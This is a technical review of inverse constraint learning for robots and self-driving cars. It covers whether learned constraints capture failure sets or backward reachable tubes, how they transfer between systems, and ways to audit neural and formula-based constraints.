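Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, ask which of the two sets ICL recovers. They begin with a lemma about an expert who earns as much reward as possible while staying out of the failure set. They prove that an instruction to stay out of the whole BRT would lead to the same optimal policies:

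- An expert who never enters the failure set never enters the BRT either, because anyone who enters the BRT ends up in the failure set.
- An expert who never enters the BRT never enters the failure set, because the BRT includes it.

The two instructions therefore permit the same policies, so the best policies are the same under both. A perfect driver who has only promised not to hit the wall will drive just like one who has promised always to leave enough room to stop. An auditor can't tell from recordings of safe driving which promise the driver made.

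The argument relies on the assumption that entering the BRT leads to failure. But the formal definition of the BRT includes some states only because the worst possible disturbance would cause a failure from there. An expert could pass through such a state unharmed if disturbances were mild, and the recording would then count as evidence that the state is safe.

The lemma leaves a tie between the failure set and the BRT, and Qadri and colleagues' main theorem establishes how an idealised version of ICL breaks it. The algorithm first trains a policy with no constraint at all. Because the training also rewards randomness, this policy visits every state at least occasionally. The expert in the theorem is random in the same way, and visits every state outside the BRT at least occasionally. A classifier then compares how often the two visit each state s:

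$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

Each ρ is a frequency of visits. If a state accounts for 2% of the learner's visits and 1% of the expert's, its score is log 2, or about 0.7. If the expert never visits the state, the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. The expert never visits the BRT and visits everything else, so the states with infinite scores are exactly the BRT. With a perfect classifier, one round of the algorithm is enough.

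The result depends heavily on the assumption that the experts cover every safe state, because any safe state they miss also gets an infinite score. The procedure therefore finds the states that no expert visited, and these make up the BRT only if coverage is complete. Otherwise the learned constraint also includes safe places that nobody had a reason to visit, like the nonexistent walls in Kim and colleagues' maze. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert is unlikely to cover every safe state in practice, but they show that the same proof works for the combined visits of experts on several tasks, which should cover more of them.

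The theorem also concerns a procedure that forbids whatever the experts avoided. Some ICL methods instead favour allowing states. The method of Anwar and colleagues does this through a term used in training. The failure set explains optimal safe behaviour just as well as the BRT does, so a method that favours small constraints could in principle learn the failure set, or something between the two.

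The network's inputs also limit which constraints it can represent. A network that receives only a car's position can't forbid being at 35 metres when the speed is 20 metres per second while allowing the same position at 5 metres per second. Experts do pass that point at low speed, so with good coverage the network would have to allow it at any speed and would forbid only the wall. Anwar and colleagues retrained their network on position alone before moving it to a different robot, which may partly explain why the transfer worked.

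### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car whose state consisted of two coordinates and a heading. The car had to drive between various start and goal points without touching a round obstacle of radius 1. By default, it moved forward at a speed of 0.6. The agile version could change this speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at a rate of up to 1.5. For the sluggish version, both limits were 0.7. A disturbance could push either version at up to 0.6 along each axis.

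The two cars have different BRTs because of these numbers. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest disturbance, which is about 0.85 when the pushes along both axes combine, so it can back away from the obstacle at the last moment. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it is close to the obstacle and facing it, the disturbance can push it in.

For each version, the researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on them. They also calculated the true BRTs from the obstacle and the equations of motion, using a numerical solver that divided the state space into eight million cells. The solver's BRT was larger for the sluggish car than for the agile one. The states that the learned networks scored as very likely unsafe formed shapes that resembled the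 corresponding car's BRT. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which they limited to about 200 because each extra task required training another policy.

The numerical scores are harder to interpret. Qadri and colleagues report accuracy and related measures averaged over three random seeds, and they treat these as evidence that the networks approximate the BRTs. But according to the chart's caption, the scores compare the learned set with the true failure set. If the caption is correct, a high score for the sluggish car would count against their claim, because its BRT is supposed to be noticeably larger than the obstacle. The plots do support the claim, but they cover only one obstacle and a three-dimensional state, which is a narrow test. For anyone who accepts its assumptions, the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments.

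According to Qadri and colleagues, researchers tended to assume that ICL recovers the failure set because they usually tested it on agile systems. For a robot that can stop or turn almost instantly, the BRT and the failure set are nearly the same, so researchers can't tell from an experiment which one ICL has recovered.

Zhang and colleagues' more recent method aims to learn the constraint itself. It uses a learned model of the robot's movements to generate alternatives to the experts' behaviour. Each alternative replaces a short stretch of an optimal expert's run with different actions. Its total is the reward earned during the new stretch plus the most the robot could still earn afterwards without breaking the constraint. Zhang and colleagues prove that if this total exceeds the expert's, the new stretch must contain a violation. If a stretch ends with a crash unavoidable but not yet under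 way, its total is minus infinity, because every continuation breaks the constraint. The ideal test therefore never counts a stretch as a violation merely because it enters the BRT.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues estimate the later reward from the experts' recordings. They also raise the average cost of the whole stretch, which can include steps before the violation, so the finished network may still blur the distinction. In their maze experiments, the learned region overlapped the true one better than an existing method's did (0.71 against 0.43 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). But they checked only states with zero velocity, where a vehicle can avoid a wall by staying still. The BRT adds practically nothing to the failure set in those states, so the experiments can't show whether the network blurs the distinction.

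Knowing how a demonstrator turns a constraint into actions can also help. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers robots with safety filters, which are programs that alter an intended action to keep it safe. Because the filter's structure is known, another robot can infer the constraint from the filtered actions. Nguyen and colleagues proved that their method converges under stated conditions and tested it on four-legged robots. Human drivers don't have a filter with a known structure, so this approach helps less with the recordings that ICL often relies on.

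### Moving a constraint to another system

Because a BRT depends on the brakes as well as the wall, a constraint learned on one system can have unintended effects on another. Suppose a constraint is learned from the car with weak brakes and applied to the car with strong ones. At 20 metres per second, the constraint requires the second car to start braking 50 metres from the wall, although it could safely wait until 25. If the car starts a run at that speed only 35 metres from the wall, it breaks the constraint immediately, so no policy can comply.

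In the opposite direction, the outcome depends on how people use the constraint. Suppose the car with weak brakes has a constraint that forbids being within 25 metres of the wall at 20 metres per second, within 6.25 metres at 10, and so on. A policy trained to satisfy this constraint over whole runs has to start braking at 50 metres, the distance this car needs to stop from 20 metres per second, because braking any later would take it into the forbidden region before it stopped. But if engineers use the same constraint as an alarm that checks only the present state, it will go off only at 25 metres and miss the states between 50 and 25 metres, where a crash is already certain.

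Qadri and colleagues analyse what happens when a new policy trains on the transferred constraint. If the original system is so agile that its BRT equals the failure set, they conclude from their lemma that the new policy avoids no states outside its own BRT. If the original system is only moderately agile and the new one is less agile, the new policy may avoid more states than its own BRT contains. It has to treat the original system's BRT as the failure set, so it also avoids states from which it could miss the obstacle but couldn't be sure of staying out of that larger region. In the braking example, there are no such extra states.

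They propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This would bring the result closer to the failure set, but not necessarily very close. For the two cars, the states forbidden by both constraints are the BRT of the car with strong brakes, which still begins 25 metres from the wall when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Alternatively, people who can write down the failure set can subtract it from the learned constraint and examine what remains.

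Learned rewards have a similar problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the reward could be any function, a reward inferred from experts who obey constraints is sure to work under all slightly different dynamics and all constraint limits only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. Demonstrations from a single system don't generally determine the reward that precisely.

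Demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can be used to infer rewards that transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of demonstrations experts have to provide. The method cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable first estimate, then chooses the dynamics that will reduce the remaining uncertainty. This is encouraging for Qadri and colleagues' proposal, though the method infers rewards, not constraints.

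### Folding the constraint into the reward

Some researchers doubt that learning a separate constraint is worthwhile. Standard ICL nests three optimisations. The outermost chooses the cost function c, the next chooses a multiplier λ that sets how heavily the cost counts, and the innermost trains a policy on the reward r − λc. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) point out that the multiplier is often redundant. If the network can represent every positive multiple of any cost function it can represent, it can learn λc directly. They prove that for such networks the three-level problem has the same optimal value as a two-level one. Under a further condition, the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

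Hugessen and colleagues compared this simpler approach with a standard ICL method on five simulated robot tasks, using five random seeds. Even the basic version had fewer violations by most measures. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation, on average across the tasks. Results varied widely between seeds, and the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies, so they don't claim that the simpler approach is always better. They say it was easier to tune, since they adjusted only one setting for each task.

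Yue and colleagues studied the same simplification, in which the algorithm learns a correction to add to the reward. They calculated upper limits on how much data each approach needs. The limit for standard ICL is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Standard ICL also converged more slowly on the original task in their experiments, although comparing upper limits doesn't prove that it always needs more data.

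The simplification can cause problems when the reward changes. Liu and colleagues' two paths showed how a fixed penalty can stop working, and Yue and colleagues work out another case on a small grid. The goal is worth 10 points, the discount factor is 0.7, and a forbidden square lies on the direct route. A correction of −3 on that square makes the agent go round, because from the square before it, going straight on is worth −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.4. When Yue and colleagues double the goal reward and make movement along the detour less reliable, going straight on is worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0, so the agent goes through the forbidden square.

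In fact, a much smaller change would have been enough. If the goal is worth R points and movement stays reliable, the agent prefers the forbidden square whenever

$$-3+0.49R>0.24R$$

This is true for any R above about 12, so raising the reward at the goal by slightly more than 20% cancels the prohibition.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. On four larger grids, they learned corrections and costs with a goal reward of 1, then raised the reward to between 2 and 15 and made movement more random. The corrections led to unsafe policies, while the learned costs, which the agent had to keep at zero, did not. In another test, on one grid, they changed only the reward and allowed a small cost budget. The correction still worked when the goal was worth 1.4 but failed at 1.6, while the learned cost worked at every value up to 2. On a simulated two-legged runner, the correction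 allowed violations after a change of just 10% in the reward, combined with some noise in the robot's observations.

Learned costs can also fail when the environment changes, because their exact size matters once the budget is positive. In another of Yue and colleagues' examples, a square has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, leaving out a discount that applies to both. A learned cost of 0.85 fits the demonstrations because it also puts the square over budget. If the floor becomes slippery, so that an agent heading for the square reaches it only 90% of the time, the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over budget. But the expected learned cost is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is within budget, so the agent may go ahead.

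Hugessen and colleagues maintain that their simplification loses nothing in transfer. They acknowledge that their method learns the cost as part of a reward, but they recommend extracting the cost and using it as a constraint in the new task, with a newly calculated multiplier. In Yue and colleagues' grid, the multiplier would grow with the reward at the goal until the agent took the detour again. Yue and colleagues tested only corrections that kept their original size, so their results don't refute this. Hugessen and colleagues argue the point mathematically, and their experiments on five tasks measure performance only where the constraint was learned. An auditor who receives such a network would need to know whether the agent treats its output as a fixed penalty or as a constraint, since the same weights can have either effect.

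Recalculating the multiplier accounts for a new reward, but it doesn't convert one car's BRT into another's. Yue and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a transferred cost will be close to optimal if the learned cost was accurate and the old and new dynamics are similar enough. Their safety guarantee for a budget of zero covers only actions that would earn extra reward by breaking the constraint in both environments, so it doesn't apply to an action that was harmless in the old environment but is dangerous in the new one.

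## Inspecting a neural constraint

A neural constraint is a network that takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns a score. Anyone who has the network can run it millions of times, but an auditor can't tell what it prohibits by reading its weights. Researchers have judged neural constraints mainly by plotting these scores, comparing them with a known true constraint, or training policies under the learned constraints. Techniques for measuring how much each input matters, or how much two functions differ, come mostly from work on learned rewards, and some need changes before they suit a constraint.

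*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) explains why it is worth examining a learned reward directly, as well as the agent trained on it. A goal can be simple even when the ways of reaching it are complicated. A visitor whose local friend is driving them to the airport can predict that they will get there without knowing which turns the friend will take. Similarly, a constraint such as "do not hit the wall" can be simpler than the behavior that satisfies it, though this is less true if the network has learned a BRT, which also depends on the brakes.

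### Querying chosen states

Each query to the network gives a definite answer about one state. For example, if the network allows a car to travel at 20 metres per second with 35 metres to the wall, the auditor can compare that answer with what people intended, but needs another query to get the answer for 34 metres.

When the state has few dimensions, a dense grid of queries covers it well. Qadri and colleagues calculated their BRTs on a grid with 200 points in each of three dimensions, or 8 million states, which a computer can score quickly. But each added dimension multiplies the number of states. A far coarser grid, with ten points in each of 22 dimensions, has 10²² states, and querying them all at a billion per second would take more than 300,000 years. A highway-driving task used to test ICL has 76 inputs, and even two values of each make about 7.6 × 10²² combinations.

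Most of those combinations could never occur on a road, so an auditor can skip them if somebody knows which they are. The larger difficulty is that any input might matter. The written rule "stay at least 20 metres behind the car ahead" names one quantity, so a reader knows that the others are irrelevant, and a programmer can test the code with a few distances around 20. With a network, the auditor also has to show that the other inputs don't matter.

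### Plotting slices of the constraint

A slice is a map of allowed and forbidden states, made by varying two inputs over a grid and holding the others fixed. Gaurav and colleagues plotted speed against gap in this way, and their constraint looked much like a rule that sets the gap in seconds. People are good at spotting odd shapes on these maps, such as a forbidden patch in the middle of an empty road.

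The weakness of this method is that it holds some inputs fixed. Zhang and colleagues scored their maze constraints at 161 × 161 positions, all with the vehicle at rest. The full state also includes two velocity dimensions, so an equally fine grid over all four dimensions would have about 672 million points, and theirs covers one in 25,921 of them.

A partial dependence plot is meant to reduce this problem by averaging. To make one, an auditor sets a single input to a chosen value, leaves the others as they were in a set of recorded states, averages the network's scores, and repeats this for other values. Averages can mislead, though. Suppose a network forbids a gap of 35 metres only above 30 metres per second, and half of the recorded states are faster than that. The average score at 35 metres is then 0.5, the same as for a network that is undecided at every speed.

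Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew such plots for simulated robots. They added histograms of how often each value came up in testing, which show where a curve is based on few states. They knew which input to plot because they had written the true constraints themselves. An auditor with 76 inputs could draw 76 such curves, or 2,850 two-dimensional slices for each setting of the other inputs, and would still miss a prohibition that depends on three inputs together.

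### Measuring which inputs drive the score

Saliency methods can narrow down which inputs to plot. The simplest calculates the gradient, which is how much the score changes for a tiny change in each input. Another blurs one region of an image at a time and records the effect on the score. Michaud and colleagues applied both methods to learned rewards, then tested the resulting hypotheses on inputs they made by hand.

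In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block, which was in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The network that calculated the reward received an image from before each move and one from after it. It needed the first image to locate the goal, since the agent covers the block on arrival. But the gradients showed that its output depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. When they removed the block from the image, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal block, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

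They also trained networks to predict the points in video games. In Seaquest, the network relied most on the score display, because the displayed score changed at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout, the displayed score changed one step later, and the network relied mainly on the ball. These shortcuts arose even though the networks learned from the true rewards rather than imperfect human data. A constraint learned from driving could contain a similar shortcut, such as treating a lit brake light on the dashboard as the sign of danger.

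However, a surprising rule isn't always harmful. When Michaud and colleagues put permanent goals in both corners, the grid network's outputs changed greatly, but an agent trained on those outputs still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The mistake would matter in a world containing an object that made the goal blocks vanish, because the agent would head for that object. Saliency can't distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. The researchers also warn that their methods may fail to reveal a problem, which could create a false sense of security.

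These techniques appear to be largely untested on neural constraints. Gradients need particular care because scores between 0 and 1, such as those from Anwar and colleagues' network, tend to change very little near either extreme. A state deep inside a forbidden region can therefore have a gradient close to zero for every input, including the one that makes the state forbidden. Gradients are more informative near the boundary between allowed and forbidden states.

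Recent work has focused on reward models for language models, which score how good a written answer is. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that traces such a score back through the network's components, and it has been tested on two reward models with about 695 pairs of answers each. It relies on the last step of a reward model, which combines the network's internal values into one number using a single list of weights. Many constraint networks end the same way, so parts of the approach might work on them too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) estimates how much individual words and a few measured features of an answer contribute to its score. Yang (2026) objects in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that tools applied after training add their own approximation errors.

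An auditor can also fit a decision tree to the network and read the tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) cites several attempts to make rewards readable by simplifying them, and notes that this can reduce performance. Michaud and colleagues preferred to test the original network because a simplified copy may leave out the fault an auditor is looking for.

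### Searching for counterexamples

A counterexample is a state that the network misclassifies. One is enough to show a fault, and a computer can search for them much faster than a person can invent them. But the search needs a separate way to tell which classifications are wrong, such as a simulator that detects collisions or a person who reviews the most suspicious states.

An auditor can use the nominal reward to decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues generate runs with unusually high reward for training. They checked these runs against the true constraints of five simulated robot tasks, and between 92% and 100% of the runs contained a violation. An auditor could similarly search for high-reward behaviour that the network allows. Each case would suggest either a missed hazard or a mistake about what the experts were trying to do. This would be a weak test of a network trained on the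 same generated runs.

The search also has to cover enough time steps. Zhang and colleagues generated runs for a two-legged runner that had to stay on one side of a line. None of the runs violated the constraint at the first step, but 83% violated it at the last of 24 steps. A search that changed one action and checked only the next state would have found no violations.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) applies a statistical version of this idea to language reward models. It alters the prompts or the answers and tests whether a model's preferences get reliably worse. Changes to the style of the answers exposed more and larger weaknesses than controlled changes to the prompts, which suggests that some models respond more to wording than to meaning. An equivalent test for a driving constraint would change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the car ahead, and check whether the constraint's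 output changes.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) trains a second network to find the first one's mistakes. The first network scores model-generated videos of what a robot's actions would lead to. The second learns to flag scores that are too high, using cases in which the robot actually carried out the actions and did badly. For a safety constraint, the equivalent cases would be hazards that the constraint missed and somebody then ran into, which is what the constraint is supposed to prevent. A simulator could supply these cases, to the extent that it is accurate.

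### Comparing two functions by a distance

If the true constraint is available, the auditor can calculate how far the learned one is from it. Gaurav and colleagues used the mean squared error between the two. For rewards this is a poor measure, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC to ignore such differences. It first removes shaping, which consists of hints that cancel out over a run, such as a bonus for approaching the goal that the agent loses again by moving away. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

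$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Calculating it does not require training a policy. In a maze task, two learned rewards with distances below 0.1 from the true reward produced agents almost as good as one trained on the true reward. Two others, with distances above 0.4, produced much worse agents.

The result depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reached that spot, so on a sample of random movement Mirage had a distance of only 0.017 from the true reward, less than any of the learned rewards. An agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the others. On a sample that mixed random and expert movement,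 the distance rose to 0.397. An equivalent defect in a constraint would be a small region where it misses hazards and which the test data doesn't cover.

Later researchers found further problems with EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, so a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the difference between the best and worst policies. Gleave and colleagues had proved an upper bound on the loss, but it grows with the size of the rewards, so it can be useless when the rewards are large and the policies differ little. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

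EPIC would also be misleading for a constraint with a budget, because it ignores scale and constant shifts. For example, if each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and the budget is 10, doubling the cost gives an EPIC distance of 0 from the original, but the budget now allows five steps in the hazard instead of ten. Adding 1 to the cost of every step, safe or not, also leaves the distance at 0, but every run longer than ten steps then exceeds the budget. It makes more sense to compare which states the two constraints forbid.

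Zhang and colleagues did this in their mazes by dividing the area that both constraints forbid by the area that at least one forbids. Their average of 0.71 has another limitation besides the resting vehicle. The methods score positions on different scales, so the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method. The comparison therefore shows whether a network picks out the right places, but not whether its own threshold forbids too much or too little.

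Without a true constraint to check against, the auditor can only compare learned constraints with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. Agreement is less reassuring for constraints, since most ICL methods tend to forbid places that no expert visited and may agree only because they share this fault.

### Training a policy under the constraint

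Most researchers judge a learned constraint by training an agent under it and counting how often the agent violates the true constraint. Liu and colleagues' benchmark made this the common practice. Earlier teams had mostly devised their own test environments, which made results hard to compare. The benchmark added known constraints to five simulated robot tasks and to a driving task built from recordings of German highways. Liu and colleagues trained expert agents that knew the constraints, and gave the learning methods only the experts' demonstrations. They then measured how often the new agent broke the true constraint and how much reward it earned before doing so.

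No method did best everywhere. Liu and colleagues' method led to no violations for the two-legged runner but violations in 59% of runs for a swimming robot. On the highway, agents trained under the four learned constraints broke a minimum-distance limit in 19% to 41% of runs. The agent with the lowest violation rate also earned by far the least reward, largely because it often drove off the road.

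The benchmark also exposed a weakness of this kind of test. On grids of seven by seven squares, where a person can see the whole constraint at once, most methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the squares they learned to forbid were quite different from the true ones, and usually too numerous. The agent had no reason to visit the extra squares, so its behaviour didn't reveal the mistake. Gleave and colleagues describe the same problem for rewards. If a user prefers A to B to C, and the network has learned A, then C, then B, the agent correctly goes to A, but if A is blocked, it goes to C instead of B.

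In this test, faults in the agent can also look like faults in the constraint. In three of Zhang and colleagues' four mazes, a planner that knew the true walls still spent 2% to 6% of its time inside them, because the controller cut across corners. Their learned constraint led to violations in 4% to 9% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE, the main existing method they compared it with.

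Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on five simulated robots with hidden constraints. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 violated a constraint, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Robot and hidden constraint | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
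| Hopping robot, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner, position limit | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions range from 35% to 97%, and on two tasks the agents also earned more reward than with ICSDICE. The results for the runner and the walker varied a lot between seeds, and an agent that is in violation for 74 of 1,000 steps is not safe. Still, the new method learned its constraints without the 200,000 steps of worse behaviour that ICSDICE used.

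One of their further experiments shows how misleading a violation count can be. They trained a version of the network only on the generated forbidden behaviour, leaving out the terms that use the experts' runs. On average over the five tasks, this version was slightly better than the full method at ranking unsafe states above safe ones, but its threshold was so strict that it rejected every recorded step it was tested on. Agents trained under it on the runner and walker tasks committed no violations, but they hardly moved and so earned almost no reward. The full method was also too strict on all five tasks, though much less so. It accepted 20% to 68% of the steps, depending on the task, while the true constraints accepted 26% to 77%.

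All of these scores depend on a true constraint that the researchers wrote and hid from the learner. An auditor in the field doesn't have one, since there is little reason to learn a constraint that is already written down. The auditor may not have the exact reward either. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a learned approximation, the runner's violations rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell to 51 when the approximation also matched how the true reward changed from state to state, but checking that match requires the true reward.

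Recordings of careful driving that the network wasn't trained on are easier to get. If the network forbids many of the states in these recordings, it is probably over-restrictive. But the recordings can't show which unsafe states the network fails to forbid, because careful drivers avoid those states.

### Six test states for a driving constraint

Suppose an auditor receives a network with 76 inputs for the highway task. The company wants it to keep the car at 40 metres per second or less and at least 20 metres behind the car ahead, the two limits in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The network should also forbid states from which the car can no longer stay within these limits, assuming the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead holds its speed. The auditor writes down the expected verdicts before querying the network.

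| State | Own speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 60 m | Allowed |
| 2 | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 15 m | Forbidden |
| 3 | 42 m/s | 42 m/s | 100 m | Forbidden |
| 4 | 39 m/s | 39 m/s | 21 m | Allowed |
| 5 | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 25 m | Allowed |
| 6 | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 25 m | Forbidden |

In state 6, the car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second. Even with full braking, it gains 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres before their speeds match, which leaves a gap of 18.75 metres. State 5 has the same initial gap and the same speed for the car behind, so comparing the two states tests whether the network takes the speed of the car ahead into account.

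Gaurav and colleagues' network learned gaps of three to four seconds from real drivers. A similar network would probably forbid states 1, 4 and 5, and the auditor would then have to ask whether the network is too strict or the 20-metre limit is too lax.

A network that passes could still have its distance limit anywhere between 15 and 21 metres. If the limit were 16, the network would miss the hazard at every gap between 16 and 20 metres. Or the network could forbid closing on another car at more than 5 metres per second at any distance. It would classify state 6 correctly but also forbid catching up that fast with a lorry 300 metres away.

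The other 73 inputs also have the same values in all six states. The auditor could take those inputs from each of the benchmark's 3,041 recorded traffic scenes, which would need only 18,246 queries. But some inputs depend on each other, so changing the gap alone could create physically impossible scenes, and the recordings may contain few of the rare situations in which accidents happen.

The queries also don't test whether 20 metres is a sensible limit. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers that distance in two-thirds of a second, and the usual two-second rule would require 60 metres. Liu and colleagues tried limits of 40 and 60 metres, but even agents given the limit often drove off the road to keep that distance. They chose 20 metres because it made the experiment workable.

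## Learning constraints as readable formulas

After six test queries, the auditor of a driving network still can't tell whether its distance limit is 15 metres or 21. If the constraint were a formula, the auditor could read the number. Several research teams have therefore developed methods that learn constraints from demonstrations but express them as text instead of weights. Nobody has to write the constraint beforehand, and people can question and edit the result.

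Safe demonstrations alone don't determine the formula. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that the formula "true", which allows everything, fits any set of safe recordings. So does a formula that allows only the recorded runs. Roy and colleagues therefore limit the formula's length and search for one that allows as little as possible within that limit. A short formula can't just list the recordings, so it has to generalise. Whoever chooses the maximum length also influences how strict the constraint is. Several formulas may still qualify, and a theorem from 1967 rules out identifying the true one with certainty from examples of permitted behaviour alone.

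### Drawing boxes around the experts' behaviour

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, use a decision tree that needs only examples of good behaviour. Their method has five steps:

1. Describe every recorded step by a fixed list of features, such as speed and distance to a hazard.
2. Find the ranges in which the experts' values cluster, split the data on the feature that separates the clusters best, and repeat within each range. The result is a set of boxes that contain the experts' behaviour.
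3. Write a formula that is true everywhere outside the boxes. It is a list of clauses joined by "or", and each clause is one or more comparisons joined by "and".
4. Train an agent that incurs a cost of 1 whenever the formula is true.
5. Delete the clauses that the agent rarely violated during training.

In their example, an agent has to get from the bottom left of a square, at (0.1, 0.1), to the top right, at (0.9, 0.9). The experts go along the bottom and then up the right-hand side to avoid a forbidden rectangle. The tree covers their paths with two boxes, which gives a formula of six clauses. Only one remains after step 5, where ∧ means "and":

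$$x>0.1\ \land\ x<0.7\ \land\ y>0.3$$

An agent without the constraint would cut straight through this region, so it often violates the clause. It has little reason to enter the areas covered by the other five clauses.

Step 5 makes the constraint much shorter but also changes what it forbids. One of the deleted clauses was x < 0.1. Without it, an agent whose next task had its goal at the top of the left edge could drive straight up that edge, where no expert went. Deletion shows only that one agent seldom violated the clause on one task. For their published formulas, Baert and colleagues deleted clauses with a violation rate below 0.001, so a clause that the agent violated once in 2,000 checks would be deleted even if that violation was disastrous.

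The example also contradicts Baert and colleagues' claim that the boxes together form a convex set, a claim they use to argue that a policy is safe. In a convex set, the straight line between any two allowed points contains only allowed points. Here, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is forbidden.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, Point and Car, which had to reach a target (Goal) or push a box to one (Push) while avoiding hazards. Agents trained under the learned formulas came close to the experts in both reward and cost. The table shows Point's results on the Goal task under formulas learned from other robots and tasks.

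| Source of the formula | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point, Push | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car, Push | 0.1 | 13.9 |

A readable formula can still transfer poorly. The formulas from the Push task were so strict that the Point robot earned almost no reward. The formula from the other robot preserved most of the reward but raised the cost by nearly half.

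The formula for Point's Goal task shows what an auditor can learn by reading. It begins with limits on acceleration and speed, but the task penalises only hazards, so these limits probably reflect the experts' habits. Another clause forbids readings above 1.0 on one hazard sensor, which is already the sensor's maximum. Step 5 should have deleted any clause that can never be violated, so the threshold was presumably something like 0.997 before rounding. The later clauses are harder to follow. One combines seven comparisons on four sensors, and few readers could picture the arrangement of hazards it forbids.

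### Auditing a formula learned from German highways

Baert and colleagues also ran the method on recordings of traffic on German highways. The features were the car's forward and sideways speed, its distance from each edge of the road, and the positions of the nearest cars ahead and behind in its own lane and the lanes on either side. The simplest clauses make each of the following a violation:

- a forward speed below 20.67 m/s or above 47.47 m/s;
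- a sideways speed of more than about 0.95 m/s in either direction;
- a gap of less than 18.83 metres to the car ahead or the car behind in the same lane;
- a distance of less than 4.42 metres from the left edge of the road or 2.02 metres from the right.

A lower limit of 20.67 m/s (74 km/h) means that a car slowing down for a traffic jam violates the constraint at every step until it speeds up again. The recordings presumably contained little or no driving in jams. An auditor who spotted the problem could delete the speed clause, which would be impossible with a network's weights, but a car queueing five metres behind another would still violate the limit on the gap.

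Converting the formula into a cost makes things worse. The cost is 1 whether the car violates one clause or several. At 15 m/s the car is already violating the speed clause, so driving two metres behind the next car incurs the same cost as driving 100 metres behind it. The constraint therefore stops discouraging tailgating when traffic slows down. The car also incurs a cost when another car tailgates it, which it may be unable to prevent.

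The formula is too lenient at high speed because none of its clauses relates the gap to forward speed. It may allow a car travelling at 47 m/s to follow another at 19 metres, a gap of 0.4 seconds. Gaurav and colleagues' network, trained on similar recordings, required three to four seconds. The formula's inputs also leave out the speed of other cars, so it treats a steady gap the same as one that is closing fast.

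A longer clause makes it a violation to stay in the right-hand lane when the left lane is clear for more than about 325 metres behind and 345 metres ahead. The agent therefore tends to move left when the left lane is empty. Baert and colleagues call it "debatable" whether this is desirable. German traffic law generally requires drivers to keep right.

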